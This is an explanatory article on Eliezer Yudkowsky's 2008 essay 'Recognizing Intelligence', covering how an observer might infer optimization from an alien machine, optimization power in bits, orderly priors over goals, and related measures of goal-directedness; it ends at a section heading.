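# Yudkowsky's "Recognizing Intelligence": inferring optimization from an alien machine of unknown purpose

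## The alien machine and the problem it poses

"Recognizing Intelligence" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. It asks whether an observer can tell that an unfamiliar object is the work of an intelligence without knowing what the object is for. Yudkowsky imagines landing on an alien planet and finding what looks like a highly sophisticated machine made of gleaming chrome. The cables running through it carry large electrical currents. They are made of a superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance, and this one is remarkable because it is flexible and works at high temperatures and under heavy current. Dozens of perfectly meshed gears turn at speed. Yudkowsky has no hypothesis about what the machine does, but he would still conclude that someone intelligent had made it. He finds this conclusion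 obviously reasonable, even though his own definition of intelligence seems to rule it out.

The essay appeared on 7 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. It belongs to a series on what intelligence is, whose posts are dated in the archive at GreaterWrong (2008), a site that mirrors them. "Expected Creative Surprises" appeared on 24 October, a post on a numerical measure of optimization on 27 October, and one defining intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization on 28 October. Yudkowsky names "Building Something Smarter", of 2 November, as the immediate predecessor. In it he argued that a creation can outdo its creator, as Deep Blue outplayed its programmers at chess. "Lawful Creativity" followed on 8 November. Regular readers of the blog had therefore recently seen intelligence defined as the ability to hit small targets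 in a large space of possibilities when they read about the alien machine.

Yudkowsky uses aliens because he wants an observer who makes as few assumptions as possible. He complains that aliens in film and television tend to think and act like present-day middle-class Westerners, however inhuman they look, so viewers can easily guess what they want. Anyone who seriously tries to imagine real aliens has to assume less, which is difficult for people who don't notice their own assumptions. The observer of the alien machine does not even guess at its makers' ultimate goals.

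### Optimization, with or without a mind

The definition relies on the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that reliably steers outcomes into a small part of what was possible. Yudkowsky recalls how he arrived at this idea in his post *My Naturalistic Awakening* (25 September 2008). Around 2002 he had been treating human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, one with foresight and the other blind. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that was neither a mind nor evolution. The effect forced a certain event to happen, and so it also forced the chain of earlier events that led to it. This third case made him ask what all three had in common, and his answer was that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible.

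Many researchers would have said "achieves goals" instead. Yudkowsky avoids the phrase because a goal suggests someone who wants something, and his fictional effect had no wants.

When a process steers in this sense, an onlooker can predict its outcome without being able to predict the steps. Someone who plays chess against Deep Blue can be fairly sure of losing and still have no idea which moves the computer will make. With a billiard shot, by contrast, one normally has to work through every collision to know where the balls will come to rest, as Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Optimization*. In a comment below that post, he added that an optimization process reaches its destination from a range of starting conditions. If any nudge would make a chain of events end somewhere else, calling its end point a target adds nothing to the description.

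Describing where a process is steering requires a preference ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes from worse to better. Nobody has to hold this ranking consciously. For a chess program, it puts wins above draws and draws above losses. For natural selection, which has no mind, it puts organisms that leave more surviving offspring above those that leave fewer.

Yudkowsky distinguishes terminal values, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental values, which it wants because they help it get something else. His example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) is a person who wants chocolate. The chocolate is in a supermarket a mile away, so the person needs to drive there and pockets the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. The person no longer has a reason to drive or carry the keys, because both were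 only means of getting chocolate. On the alien planet, the observer knows nothing about the terminal values.

In probability theory, a prior is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to the possible hypotheses before seeing the evidence. A doctor who knows that a disease is rare starts with a low prior for it, so the disease may still be unlikely after one positive test.

### Optimization power in bits

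Yudkowsky put a number on steering in September and restated it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the post of 27 October. The calculation needs two things. One is a preference ordering. The other is a measure on the space of outcomes, a rule for how much weight each possible outcome gets; where the outcomes are finite in number, simple counting will do. Take all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually occurred, add up their weight, and divide by the weight of the whole space. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done equally well or better. Since these chances soon become absurdly small, Yudkowsky expresses them in bits:

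optimization power = −log₂ (weight of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one ÷ weight of all possible outcomes)

Suppose an engineer could have produced any of 1,024 equally weighted designs, and 4 of them, including the one the engineer found, rank at least as high as that one. Their share is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2^8, the engineer has exerted 8 bits of optimization power. Each additional bit halves the share, so the single best design would have scored 10 bits, and 20 bits correspond to a share of about one in a million.

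Real objects involve far larger numbers. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which he estimates contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Hardly any arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle. Shuffling just the parts of the air conditioner would produce thousands of arrangements, nearly all of them worse for the driver. The Corolla isn't optimal, since better cars are possible, but its designers still had to find one of the tiny fraction of arrangements that make a car that runs. Yudkowsky acknowledges that no one can calculate the exact figure for a car. He treats the formula as an ideal that practical judgments approximate.

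The number matters for recognizing intelligence because it also measures how surprising an outcome would be without optimization. If designs were drawn at random, an outcome as good as the engineer's would turn up once in 256 tries. A high score is therefore evidence, sometimes very strong evidence, that an optimization process was at work.

But the score depends on both the design and the ranking. A customer with different tastes might rate 900 of the same 1,024 designs at least as good as the winning one, counting the winner itself. The share would then be 900/1,024, and the optimization power would drop from 8 bits to about 0.19, even though the object hasn't changed.

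### A counterexample to the definition

Not knowing an agent's preferences would not by itself prevent an observer from recognizing it as an optimizer. Yudkowsky had a procedure for this case, in which the observer uses some of the evidence to support the hypothesis that an optimization process is present, some to infer what it prefers, and some to infer how powerful it is. These conclusions must then improve the observer's predictions of the remaining evidence enough to make up for the evidence used to reach them. If they do, the observer has made what Yudkowsky calls an epistemic profit.

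The traveller on the alien planet has not watched any aliens at work or formed a theory of what they like, so he has no ranking to put into the formula. He cannot say which designs are at least as good as the one in front of him, so he has no target to measure and cannot calculate a number of bits. He therefore seems to have no evidence of optimization, yet he is confident that an intelligence made the machine. Either his confidence is misplaced, or he is using some ranking without noticing, or people can recognize intelligence without any reference to optimization.

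Yudkowsky raises the third possibility as an objection to his own account, that the machine may show intelligence can do without the notion of an optimization process. The objection is serious because he had just spent two weeks explaining intelligence in terms of optimization. In the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence*, part of a later project to reread the old posts in order, the traveller infers only an "optimization process", with no mention of intelligence. This weaker conclusion is more cautious but does little to resolve the problem, because the formula for optimization power still requires a preference ordering.

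Yudkowsky does not accept the objection, because recognizing intelligence requires a concept that includes some things and excludes others, and the objection leaves unexplained what separates them here. If the traveller had no standard for judging the object or its parts, then as far as he could tell, a random volume of air or a clump of dirt would be just as good a design. He would have no more reason to call the chrome object a machine than to call a cloud one. Yudkowsky compares hypothesizing a designer under those conditions to hypothesizing that elves arrange the dust in his rooms.

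So the intuition that seemed to count against the definition has a problem too. The traveller singles out the machine, and he must be using some standard to do it, yet by assumption he has no idea what the machine is supposed to achieve.

### The September version and Hanson's comment

Yudkowsky had already used the alien machine in *Optimization*, his first summary of these ideas, posted on 13 September 2008, eight weeks before the essay. In the eighth of its eleven bulleted remarks, he imagines coming across alien machinery in space, without the planet, chrome or gears of the later version. As in the essay, the cables carry large currents and prove to be flexible high-temperature superconductors, and the finder infers optimization without inferring the aliens' final goals. This is possible, he notes in passing, because the cables are an excellent solution to a practical problem that many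 different goals would raise. He does not treat the example as a threat to the definition in this earlier post.

Hanson stated the threat more clearly in the first comment on the post, writing that "without a narrow enough prior on the space of possible preferences", any behavior might be explained as the optimization of some preferences. The 1,024 designs show that he was right. For each one, even the most useless, some preference ordering ranks it alone at the top, and under that ordering its maker exerted the full 10 bits. An observer who is free to choose the ranking after seeing the object can find strong optimization even in a heap of scrap, and so can't distinguish optimized objects from any others. Hanson added that, curiously, this didn't seem to cause much of a problem in practice.

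Yudkowsky returned to the same worry in October with the example of a coin flipped 30 times, producing a random-looking string of heads and tails. An observer needs some way to rule out that a mind wanted exactly that string, and so hit a target with odds of about one in a billion. His test is whether supposing a preference shortens the description of events. Here it doesn't, because describing a preference for that string takes as many bits as writing down the 30 results. A preference inferred from the outcome doesn't explain it if the observer can't use that preference for anything else.

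Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson in September had started from the same principle, that beliefs about a system's preferences are meaningful when they yield predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. He thought the prior people actually rely on is that preferences are stable. Most things that are useful to describe as optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than it takes to observe them repeatedly. In his view, an observer who has learned to expect this needs no further assumption about preferences to make sense of natural selection or an alien mind. He also mentioned that things of the same class, such as humans, often have similar preferences, but this is little help with the first alien anyone meets.

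This is a modest assumption, and it explains Hanson's puzzle about practice. Someone who watches a chess program play forty games, and assumes it has the same goal in each, will soon discard the theory that it was trying to lose. It is less clear whether the assumption is narrow enough in general. Another commenter, writing as Caledonian, objected that people already have elaborate ideas, modelled on themselves, of what intelligent beings ought to prefer, and that anyone who speculates about real aliens must justify any restrictions he places on their possible preferences. It is at least easier to justify assuming that aliens' preferences are stable over time than assuming that they like company or comfort.

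The larger gap is that the September reply depends on repeated observation. An observer who sees an agent act many times can infer its stable preferences from the pattern in its actions. On the alien planet, the makers are absent and the traveller sees only one object. However long he watches its gears turn, he still can't name anything its makers wanted.

The essay of 7 November continues from this reply. Yudkowsky still suspects that an alien's wants do not change at random from one moment to the next, but he now uses that suspicion to try something harder, which is to infer the presence of an intelligence from a single artifact without identifying the intelligence's goal. Since the suspicion is compatible with an enormous number of purposes and favors none of them, he has to explain how it can be enough to tell a machine from a rainstorm.

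## How the inference works without a known goal

In Yudkowsky's account, the traveller can distinguish the machine from a cloud or a clump of dirt by examining its parts. He can judge the casing, the gears and the cables one at a time by how well each does a job he understands, even if he doesn't know what the whole machine is for.

### Jobs that many goals share

Metal is hard and keeps its shape for a long time. Someone who is trying to do the same thing for a long time can often keep doing it the same way, so it makes sense to build the equipment from something that lasts. Metal is one way to make things that keep their form and function, and other durable materials might also work.

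Gears carry mechanical force from one place to another. Most random shapes turning against each other would fail to mesh or would fly apart. Yudkowsky presumes that it is more efficient to generate force in one central place and distribute it than to generate it wherever it is needed, so makers with very different projects would want to move it around. The superconducting cables do a similar job for electricity. Moving force and moving electricity are shared subproblems, practical problems that arise in pursuing many different goals. The traveller can therefore rank conductors by how much current they lose, and sets of gears by how reliably they pass on force, without knowing what the current or the force is for.

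A commenter under the essay objected that this still requires guessing at a purpose. Bombs are machines that are supposed to fly apart, and if a set of gears had that purpose, holding together would be a flaw. The traveller does guess at a function, but the guess is about instrumental value and only has to be right fairly often. An alien who wanted flying fragments could get them from almost any badly cut shapes and would have little reason to make dozens of gears that mesh.

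Yudkowsky later restated the argument in *Instrumental convergence*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. The object is now a structure of giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables, and he compares two possible goals for its builders, making diamonds and making paperclips. The products might have almost nothing in common, since a diamond need not contain any iron. But both makers have to get energy to where they work, and the best way to transport it is probably much the same for both. He concedes that superconductors may not be the best way, but claims that the best way, whatever it is, would vary little between the two goals.

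### An orderly prior

These subproblems are common to many goals but not to all. Some exceptions are trivial, such as an alien who wants paperclips made without superconductors. A more important exception is an agent whose preferences at each time and place are unrelated to its preferences at any other. By the time this agent had finished a durable machine, it would want something else. Yudkowsky therefore limits his claim to goals with some regularity across times and places. He thinks maximum-entropy goals probably don't share the subproblems, because such goals have no pattern and an agent is equally likely to want any arrangement of matter.

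Yudkowsky argues that the traveller with "no hypothesis" about the goal cannot name it but still expects it to have some order, rather than spreading his belief evenly over every conceivable ranking. Yudkowsky's example is a visitor who sees aliens making cheesecakes over and over, in many places and at many times, and concludes that they like cheesecake rather than putting it down to coincidence. The visitor had no earlier opinion about aliens and cheesecake, but his readiness to recognize a repeated preference for anything was a prior.

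Suppose there are 1,000 possible dishes, and the visitor finds cheesecake in all ten kitchens he enters. If the cooks choose dishes at random, the chance of this is 1 in 10³⁰. If they all share one lasting favorite, which was equally likely to be any of the dishes, the chance is 1 in 1,000. The evidence is therefore 10²⁷ times more probable if the cooks share a favorite than if they choose at random. This ratio is called the Bayes factor. After only one kitchen, both chances are 1 in 1,000, so the Bayes factor is 1.

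The traveller has seen only one machine, so he is like the visitor who has seen only one kitchen. He also needs to know some physics, in particular that many kinds of stable goals require durable parts and ways of moving force and energy. He needs both to expect anything about a single object. The essay adds this point to the September reply to Hanson.

An orderly prior can be written as a formula. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) includes two options. One gives every possible goal the same weight. The other gives a goal the weight 2^(−λℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits and λ is a constant. With λ set to 1, each extra bit of description halves the weight. Arbital's rougher version takes all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as workable goals. The 1,000-bit limit excludes nearly all possible goals. Specifying an arbitrary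 order for the 1,024 designs in the engineer's example takes about 8,770 bits, so a ranking that fits into 1,000 bits must follow some rule.

A goal can have a short description and still be unstable, as with "cheesecake on even days, paperclips on odd days", which changes daily. A goal that never changes might also take volumes to describe. The 2008 argument depends on the goal being stable, or at least changing slowly enough that a durable machine is worth building.

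*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) includes an experiment that shows how much can depend on assumptions about stability. A simulated object moves around a grid that contains four colored balloons. The calculation compares the explanation that the object is an agent trying to reach one of the balloons, with nothing to indicate which, against the explanation that it is a device that reacts by rule to whatever is in front of it. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half. When the object went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. When it moved at random for 100 steps, the probability of the device explanation rose to 0.92.

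In another run the object set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. When the researchers assumed that agents never change their goals, the device explanation was better by a factor of about a trillion. When they allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation of the same path was better by a factor of about 700 trillion. Yudkowsky likewise accepts that a mind may change its goals, and he declares an agent unrecognizable only if its goals resemble the snow on an untuned television. But Orseau and colleagues supplied a list of four simple goals, a far narrower prior than the traveller could justify on an alien planet.

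### Goals without any pattern

Yudkowsky argues that if the traveller expected no order in alien goals, aliens would seem equally likely to design any configuration of matter, including desk dust and rainstorms. He doesn't prove this, but a small example shows why it is true.

Suppose there are N possible designs, and every way of ranking them from worst to best is equally likely to be the maker's. There are N! such rankings (N × (N−1) × … × 1). Suppose also that the maker is a perfect optimizer who always builds the design at the top. To count the rankings that have a particular design at the top, fix it there and let the other N−1 designs take any order, which they can do in (N−1)! ways. So

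P(this design | perfect optimizer) = (N−1)! ÷ N! = 1/N

If every ranking of N possible designs is equally likely to be an optimizer's goal, the optimizer has a 1/N chance of building any given design. With three designs, for example, there are six rankings, and each design comes top in two of them. Someone who picks blindly also has a 1/N chance of building any given design, so the Bayes factor is 1 for every design. With 1,024 designs, the best gearbox and the worst heap of scrap each have a 1/1,024 chance on either hypothesis, so finding one of them is no evidence about whether a mind was involved. A clumsier optimizer that sometimes builds its second or third choice is no easier to detect, because every design is also equally likely to be ranked second or third.

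The proof also works under a weaker assumption, symmetry. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines this for probability distributions over utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. A distribution is symmetric if swapping outcomes with one another leaves the probabilities unchanged. The 1/N result needs only this kind of symmetry over the designs, provided that the maker breaks ties at random.

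The inference does depend, though, on what the goals rank. Suppose they rank final states of the world, and the maker must choose between a tool that leads to one final state and a tool that leaves a choice among three others. If all rankings of the four states are equally likely, the favorite is among those three with probability 3/4, so a perfect optimizer picks the flexible tool with that probability. A coin flip would pick it with probability 1/2, so seeing the flexible tool favors the optimizer by a Bayes factor of 1.5. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) contains mathematical results of this kind. In one of its examples, an agent that looks one step ahead is equally likely to prefer left or right, but when the agent looks further ahead, left is best for fewer reward functions than right.

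This result qualifies Yudkowsky's remark about maximum-entropy goals, which he hedged with "probably". His main point still holds, because an agent that gives a state the same value every time it reaches that state already has goals that are stable over time. If the goals rank whole histories of the world, with every moment counted separately, the histories take the place of the N designs and the Bayes factor returns to 1.

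### The link to no-free-lunch theorems

Yudkowsky compares this case to the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about search and learning. One of them shows that if every possible assignment of scores to options is equally likely, all methods of searching for the highest-scoring option perform equally well on average. A method that moves towards higher scores finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that moves towards lower ones, because the scores already seen give no information about the rest.

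The theorems describe a mind in a disordered world, but Yudkowsky also applies the idea to a mind with disordered goals. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he calls disordered preferences over an ordered universe "pretty much the same dilemma as the reverse". This is correct for search, because a searcher needs some regularity in how designs correspond to scores, and disorder in either the world or the preferences destroys that regularity. An alien with a patternless ranking of 2⁴⁰ designs would have to examine about 550 billion of them, on average, to find its favorite.

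Yudkowsky also gives a physical reason. Someone who sets a switch of unknown position to 1 removes one bit of disorder from it, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat. People accept this exchange because they care about the switch and not the photon. If their preferences did not separate things that matter from things that don't, they would have nowhere to put the disorder, and optimization would be impossible.

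Yudkowsky concludes that an alien with maximally disordered goals could not achieve them, and that nobody could detect its success if it did. The second conclusion doesn't depend on the first, since in the proof with N designs the alien succeeds every time and there is still nothing to detect. A month after the essay, Hibbard (2008) proved a no-free-lunch result about measuring intelligence, for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's formal measure, which weights an agent's results across environments. He took the result as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

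### A calculation with gears

Yudkowsky gives no figures for the alien machine, so what follows is a reconstruction with invented numbers. Suppose that, without any optimization, the parts would mesh once in 2⁴⁰ cases, or about once in a trillion. Suppose also that one orderly goal in 1,000 would lead its maker to build meshing gears. That could come about if one goal in ten requires distributing mechanical force, one maker in ten chooses gears for this over belts or pistons, and one in ten of those leaves the gears where a traveller can find them. Then

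Bayes factor = P(meshing gears | maker with an unknown orderly goal) ÷ P(meshing gears | no optimization) = (1/1,000) ÷ (1/2⁴⁰) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹

The gears are about a billion times more probable if an optimizer made them, even though 999 of every 1,000 orderly goals would not have produced them. The traveller avoids the difficulty that Hanson raised by averaging over all the goals he considers possible instead of picking one to suit the object.

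The table varies both numbers. In its last row, the goals have no pattern, so a maker builds meshing gears exactly as often as they would arise by chance.

| Share of goals that lead to meshing gears | Chance of meshing 1 in 2¹⁰ | Chance of meshing 1 in 2²⁰ | Chance of meshing 1 in 2⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 102 | 105,000 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.02 | 1,050 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1.05 | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
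| Goals without pattern | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A thousandfold error in either number changes the Bayes factor a thousandfold, but the traveller learns about the two numbers in different ways. He can estimate the chance of meshing from mechanics, provided he remembers that nature doesn't shape its materials purely at random. He can't learn the share of goals by inspecting the gears, so it has to come from his prior. The conclusion therefore rests on the assumption that orderly goals lead to meshing gears much more often than chance does. A chance of 1 in 2⁴⁰ leaves a lot of room for error, because the share could fall from one in 1,000 to one in a billion and the Bayes factor would still be about 1,100.

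The traveller also doesn't have to be confident that alien goals are orderly. If he gives that idea a probability of 1%, and otherwise expects no pattern, the share falls to about 1 in 100,000 and the Bayes factor is still about 11 million. Arbital calls a strategy "instrumentally convergent" only if at least 90% of the goals considered favor it, a much higher threshold that the article describes as arbitrary. It also warns that narrow strategies, such as mining with pickaxes, are often not the best available even when they would help. Gears may well fail that test, but they can still reveal a maker, because recognition requires only that the share of goals that favor them be far above chance.

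The traveller multiplies the Bayes factor by his prior odds, the odds he gave to an optimizer before he looked at the gears. Prior odds of one to a million become about 1,100 to 1 in favor of an optimizer, a probability of roughly 99.9%. Prior odds of one to a billion become nearly even, and odds of one to a trillion become about 1 to 900, so an optimizer would still be unlikely. A traveller who already knows that the planet has inhabitants would start with much higher odds than any of these.

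### Why improbability is not enough

The inference depends on the orderly prior, which is easy to overlook because hardly anyone doubts it. People often leave it out and reduce the argument to the claim that such improbable order must be the work of a designer. The short summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence* makes this reading easy, because it mentions the metal, the superconducting wires and the gears but leaves out any assumption about goals. In a comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence*, one reader found the gears "obvious evidence" of design, unless they had somehow evolved, and complained that the essay merely suggests that the inference can be made.

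A pattern of scratches on a rock shows why the inference also needs an estimate of how likely a maker would be to produce the pattern. Suppose the exact pattern had a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of arising by accident, the same as the gears. No subproblem shared by many goals calls for those particular scratches, so a maker with an unknown goal would be about as unlikely to produce them, and the Bayes factor is close to 1. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* rates a process by how improbable it is that its goals would be fulfilled without it. That is a reasonable way to measure a process already known to exist, but it supplies only one of the two probabilities needed to infer whether such a process exists.

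A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made a related objection to Yudkowsky's formula. The formula uses a tail probability, the chance of doing at least as well as the actual outcome, and the commenter said this commits the same fallacy as p-values, which many scientists use to test hypotheses. The evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the actual outcome would be with an optimizer, compared with how probable it would be without one. If any optimizer would exert at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

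The objection is correct, and it applies to Yudkowsky's statement in the same post that highly optimized events are strong evidence for the processes that would produce them. The commenter allowed that the reasoning might work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. Suppose it is equally likely to exert any whole number of bits from 0 to 99. A result of at least 10 bits but less than 11 then has a chance of 1 in 2,048 without optimization and 1 in 100 with it. The Bayes factor is therefore about 20, far below the 1,024 that the tail probability seems to imply. For a 40-bit result, the same assumption gives a Bayes factor of about 22 billion.

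## What the argument does for the definition of intelligence

Optimization power was only one part of Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence. On 28 October 2008, ten days before the essay, he proposed that intelligence is efficient cross-domain optimization. An intelligent system has to hit small targets without using too many resources, and do so in many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones.

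Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A person can learn both methods by watching and build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, perhaps the strongest chess player in history at the time, but it could only play chess. If Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted the kick. The breadth of a mind's abilities is a matter of degree, since Yudkowsky accepts that no mind could optimize in every possible universe.

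Natural selection is broad but inefficient. It produced both the bee and the beaver, but it tests each variation by letting an organism live or die, whereas an engineer can reject a whole class of designs by thinking about what they have in common. Yudkowsky describes natural selection as design with an intelligence of zero. Taken literally, that is too low, because a large amount of optimization divided by the enormous resources it used is still more than zero.

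### From counterexample to support

The traveller uses the notion of optimization on every part of the alien machine he examines, so the example does not show, as it seemed to, that people can recognize intelligence without that notion. When he ranks the cables against other possible conductors, he has a preference ordering and a small target, which are all that the formula for optimization power requires. He lacks a ranking only for the machine as a whole.

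Yudkowsky's argument in *Recognizing Intelligence* needs optimization as its middle step. With only an orderly prior, the traveller can infer nothing about gears. He can expect durable parts and good conductors only if he also assumes that the aliens steer towards whatever they want.

This explains the traveller's judgment but doesn't rule out other explanations. One commenter thought the traveller was merely noticing that the machine resembles things people make and nothing that occurs naturally on Earth. That account fits the chrome and gears well, but it fits the superconductor less well, because the traveller admires the superconductor for doing something that human cables can't.

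The argument also supports only part of the definition. An artifact can be evidence of optimization, but it rarely shows how many resources its makers used or what else they can do. Another commenter accepted the inference to optimization but warned against ruling out an unintelligent optimizer, such as a hive or some strange evolutionary process. Yudkowsky's statement that he has recognized the product of an "alien intelligence" goes further than his argument supports. His later summary is closer, because in it the traveller infers only an optimization process.

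The traveller does have some clues about how much search the design took. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that gears mesh by accident once in 2⁴⁰ cases. Testing one random set of shapes per second would take about 35,000 years, on average, to find a set that worked. Yudkowsky attributes about 10⁴⁴ experiments to life on Earth, enough to hit a target of about 146 bits if each were an independent random draw. If a part scored far more than that, a similar number of blind draws would be a poor explanation for it. But natural selection keeps what works and varies it, so it can reach targets that blind draws would miss. The machine also combines metalworking, mechanics and electricity, which is a clue about breadth, but natural selection combines solutions from different fields too.

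### The trouble with dividing by resources

Efficiency was the least developed part of the definition. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one should divide optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization that earlier went into the system. Hanson objected that this division made little sense. He wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how output on a task depends on inputs and on features of the system. It would show how much the output would rise if a single input or feature changed. He thought it would be hard to decide which features counted as intelligence.

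Yudkowsky conceded much of this the next day in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, where he called the division "handwaving". He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Doubling the number of tries in a blind search adds only about one bit, whereas the second mind achieves 40 more bits than the first with twice the operations. Yudkowsky was willing to settle for a partial ordering, in which a mind that does better with the same resources ranks higher and some pairs of minds cannot be ranked.

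Yudkowsky wasn't convinced that production functions would help. A partial derivative also divides output by resources, though only at the margin. Economists can compare unlike inputs by their market prices, but traders set those prices, and he wanted to be able to measure the intelligence of a whole economy too. An observer who sees a mind give up two units of processing for one of memory can't tell whether memory is worth twice as much or the mind uses its processors badly. Similarly, the traveller who sees the cables can't tell whether the aliens have plenty of superconductors or are wasting a precious material.

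A commenter called Toby also objected that a task's score in bits doesn't reflect its difficulty. Suppose the task is to write 10 million identical binary digits. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more sequences would play as a pleasant song in the MP3 format, so composing one scores fewer bits, although it seems much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that does it. For someone who could only submit random sequences and hear whether they were right, the first task would be harder.

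That reply preserves the measure by distinguishing it from impressiveness. Similarly, with mass production, a person who sees that one simple program solves a thousand problems gives credit only for the program. A traveller who found a thousand identical machines would have to decide whether to count them as a thousand feats of optimization or one.

The number of bits also doesn't depend on how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best outcome of three always scores 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses utilities to try to correct this, but the resulting measure depends on how bad the worst listed outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

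### Charging for a guessed goal

Yudkowsky also wanted a definition that would let people recognize intelligence by observation, without assuming a goal at the start. He suggested giving very low probabilities to overcomplicated goals, such as a lottery's desire for six particular numbers to win on a particular day. In effect, an observer who guesses a goal after seeing the outcome has to pay for it:

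surplus = optimization power under the guessed goal − length of the goal's description in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* uses the example of 30 coin flips. If the flips produce a random-looking sequence, a preference for that sequence gives 30 bits of optimization power but takes about 30 bits to state, leaving no surplus. If the coin came up heads every time, the optimization power would again be 30 bits, but the description "all heads" might take only 5, leaving a surplus of 25.

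Luck seldom produces a surplus that large, however many goals the observer tries. Suppose he writes his descriptions in a code where none is the beginning of another. The weights 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of a description, then add up to at most 1. For a goal of length ℓ, a random outcome has a chance of at most 2^(−ℓ−s) of scoring ℓ + s bits or more. Adding up these chances over all the goals gives

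P(some goal has a surplus of at least s bits) ≤ 2^(−s)

For 25 bits, this probability is about 1 in 34 million. The penalty therefore addresses Hanson's earlier worry that an observer could choose whatever ranking suits the object.

But ruling out luck doesn't establish a purpose. "The coin always lands heads" is as short as "something wants the coin to land heads" and explains the flips equally well. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. He expects optimization to be the better explanation when people can disturb a system and lose track of its intermediate steps but still predict where it will end up. Suppose someone replaces the coin, then flips the new one from a different height, and it still lands heads. The claim about the coin has to be amended for each change, but the claim about a purpose doesn't.

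Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, built a similar charge into a formal measure of goal-directedness. It applies to a policy, which is a complete rule for what to do after any history of actions and observations. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a goal U and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

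C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ₀‖ζ) + g

C combines the length of a program, the memory it needs and the logarithm of the time it takes. D measures how far the beliefs depart from ζ₀, a standard prior that favors simple environments. If the lowest C of any policy that does as well is 900 bits, and the goal and beliefs together come to 600, then g is 300. An observer can always invent the goal of behaving exactly as the policy does, but describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so g is near zero.

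Kosoy points out that for a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power. Policies take the place of outcomes, and each has the weight 2^(−C), so good performance scores highly when only policies with a high C can match it. Her measure also partly meets Hanson's objection, because C includes time and memory, although somebody still has to decide how heavily to weight them. It would be hard to apply on the alien planet, because the traveller would need to know what the makers would do in every situation, and he has only one thing they built.

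### Bottle caps and optimizing systems

Even if Yudkowsky knew how much optimization the machine embodied, he would not know whether the machine was itself optimizing anything. In 2018 Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, illustrated the difference with a bottle cap, an example he credits largely to Abram Demski. The cap keeps water inside the bottle, which is a small part of the space the water could otherwise occupy. If an optimizer is anything whose presence makes some objective turn out much better than it otherwise would, the cap is an optimizer. Filan thought this was absurd, because the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

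Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could answer the example, because a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as something with a goal. His second example was his liver, which is hard to describe mechanically. He couldn't earn money without it, but nobody would say that it was optimizing his bank balance. He concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, instead defines an optimizing system by how the whole system behaves. It tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. One of his examples is a team building a house inside a sealed chamber. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them in the morning. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes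 where they all come to rest.

The bottle cap fails this test. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside doesn't tend to go back. Flint avoids the question about the liver by treating the person and the surrounding economy as one optimizing system, which need not contain a part that does the optimizing. His definition also counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one, because a barrier would stop the ball, while a robot moving the ball could lift it over.

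Yudkowsky draws the boundary according to how improbable the final configuration is, while Flint draws it mainly according to robustness. The traveller can assess improbability by studying an object, but to assess robustness he has to watch a system or interfere with it. He could jam a gear and see whether the machine clears it. If nothing happened, he would have learned that the machine is more like a bottle cap than a team of builders, but his evidence that somebody made it would be as strong as before. If the machine had stopped running long ago, he might not even be able to do this experiment. The system that once repaired mistakes and replaced bad parts included the machine's makers, who are gone.

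### Prediction and steering

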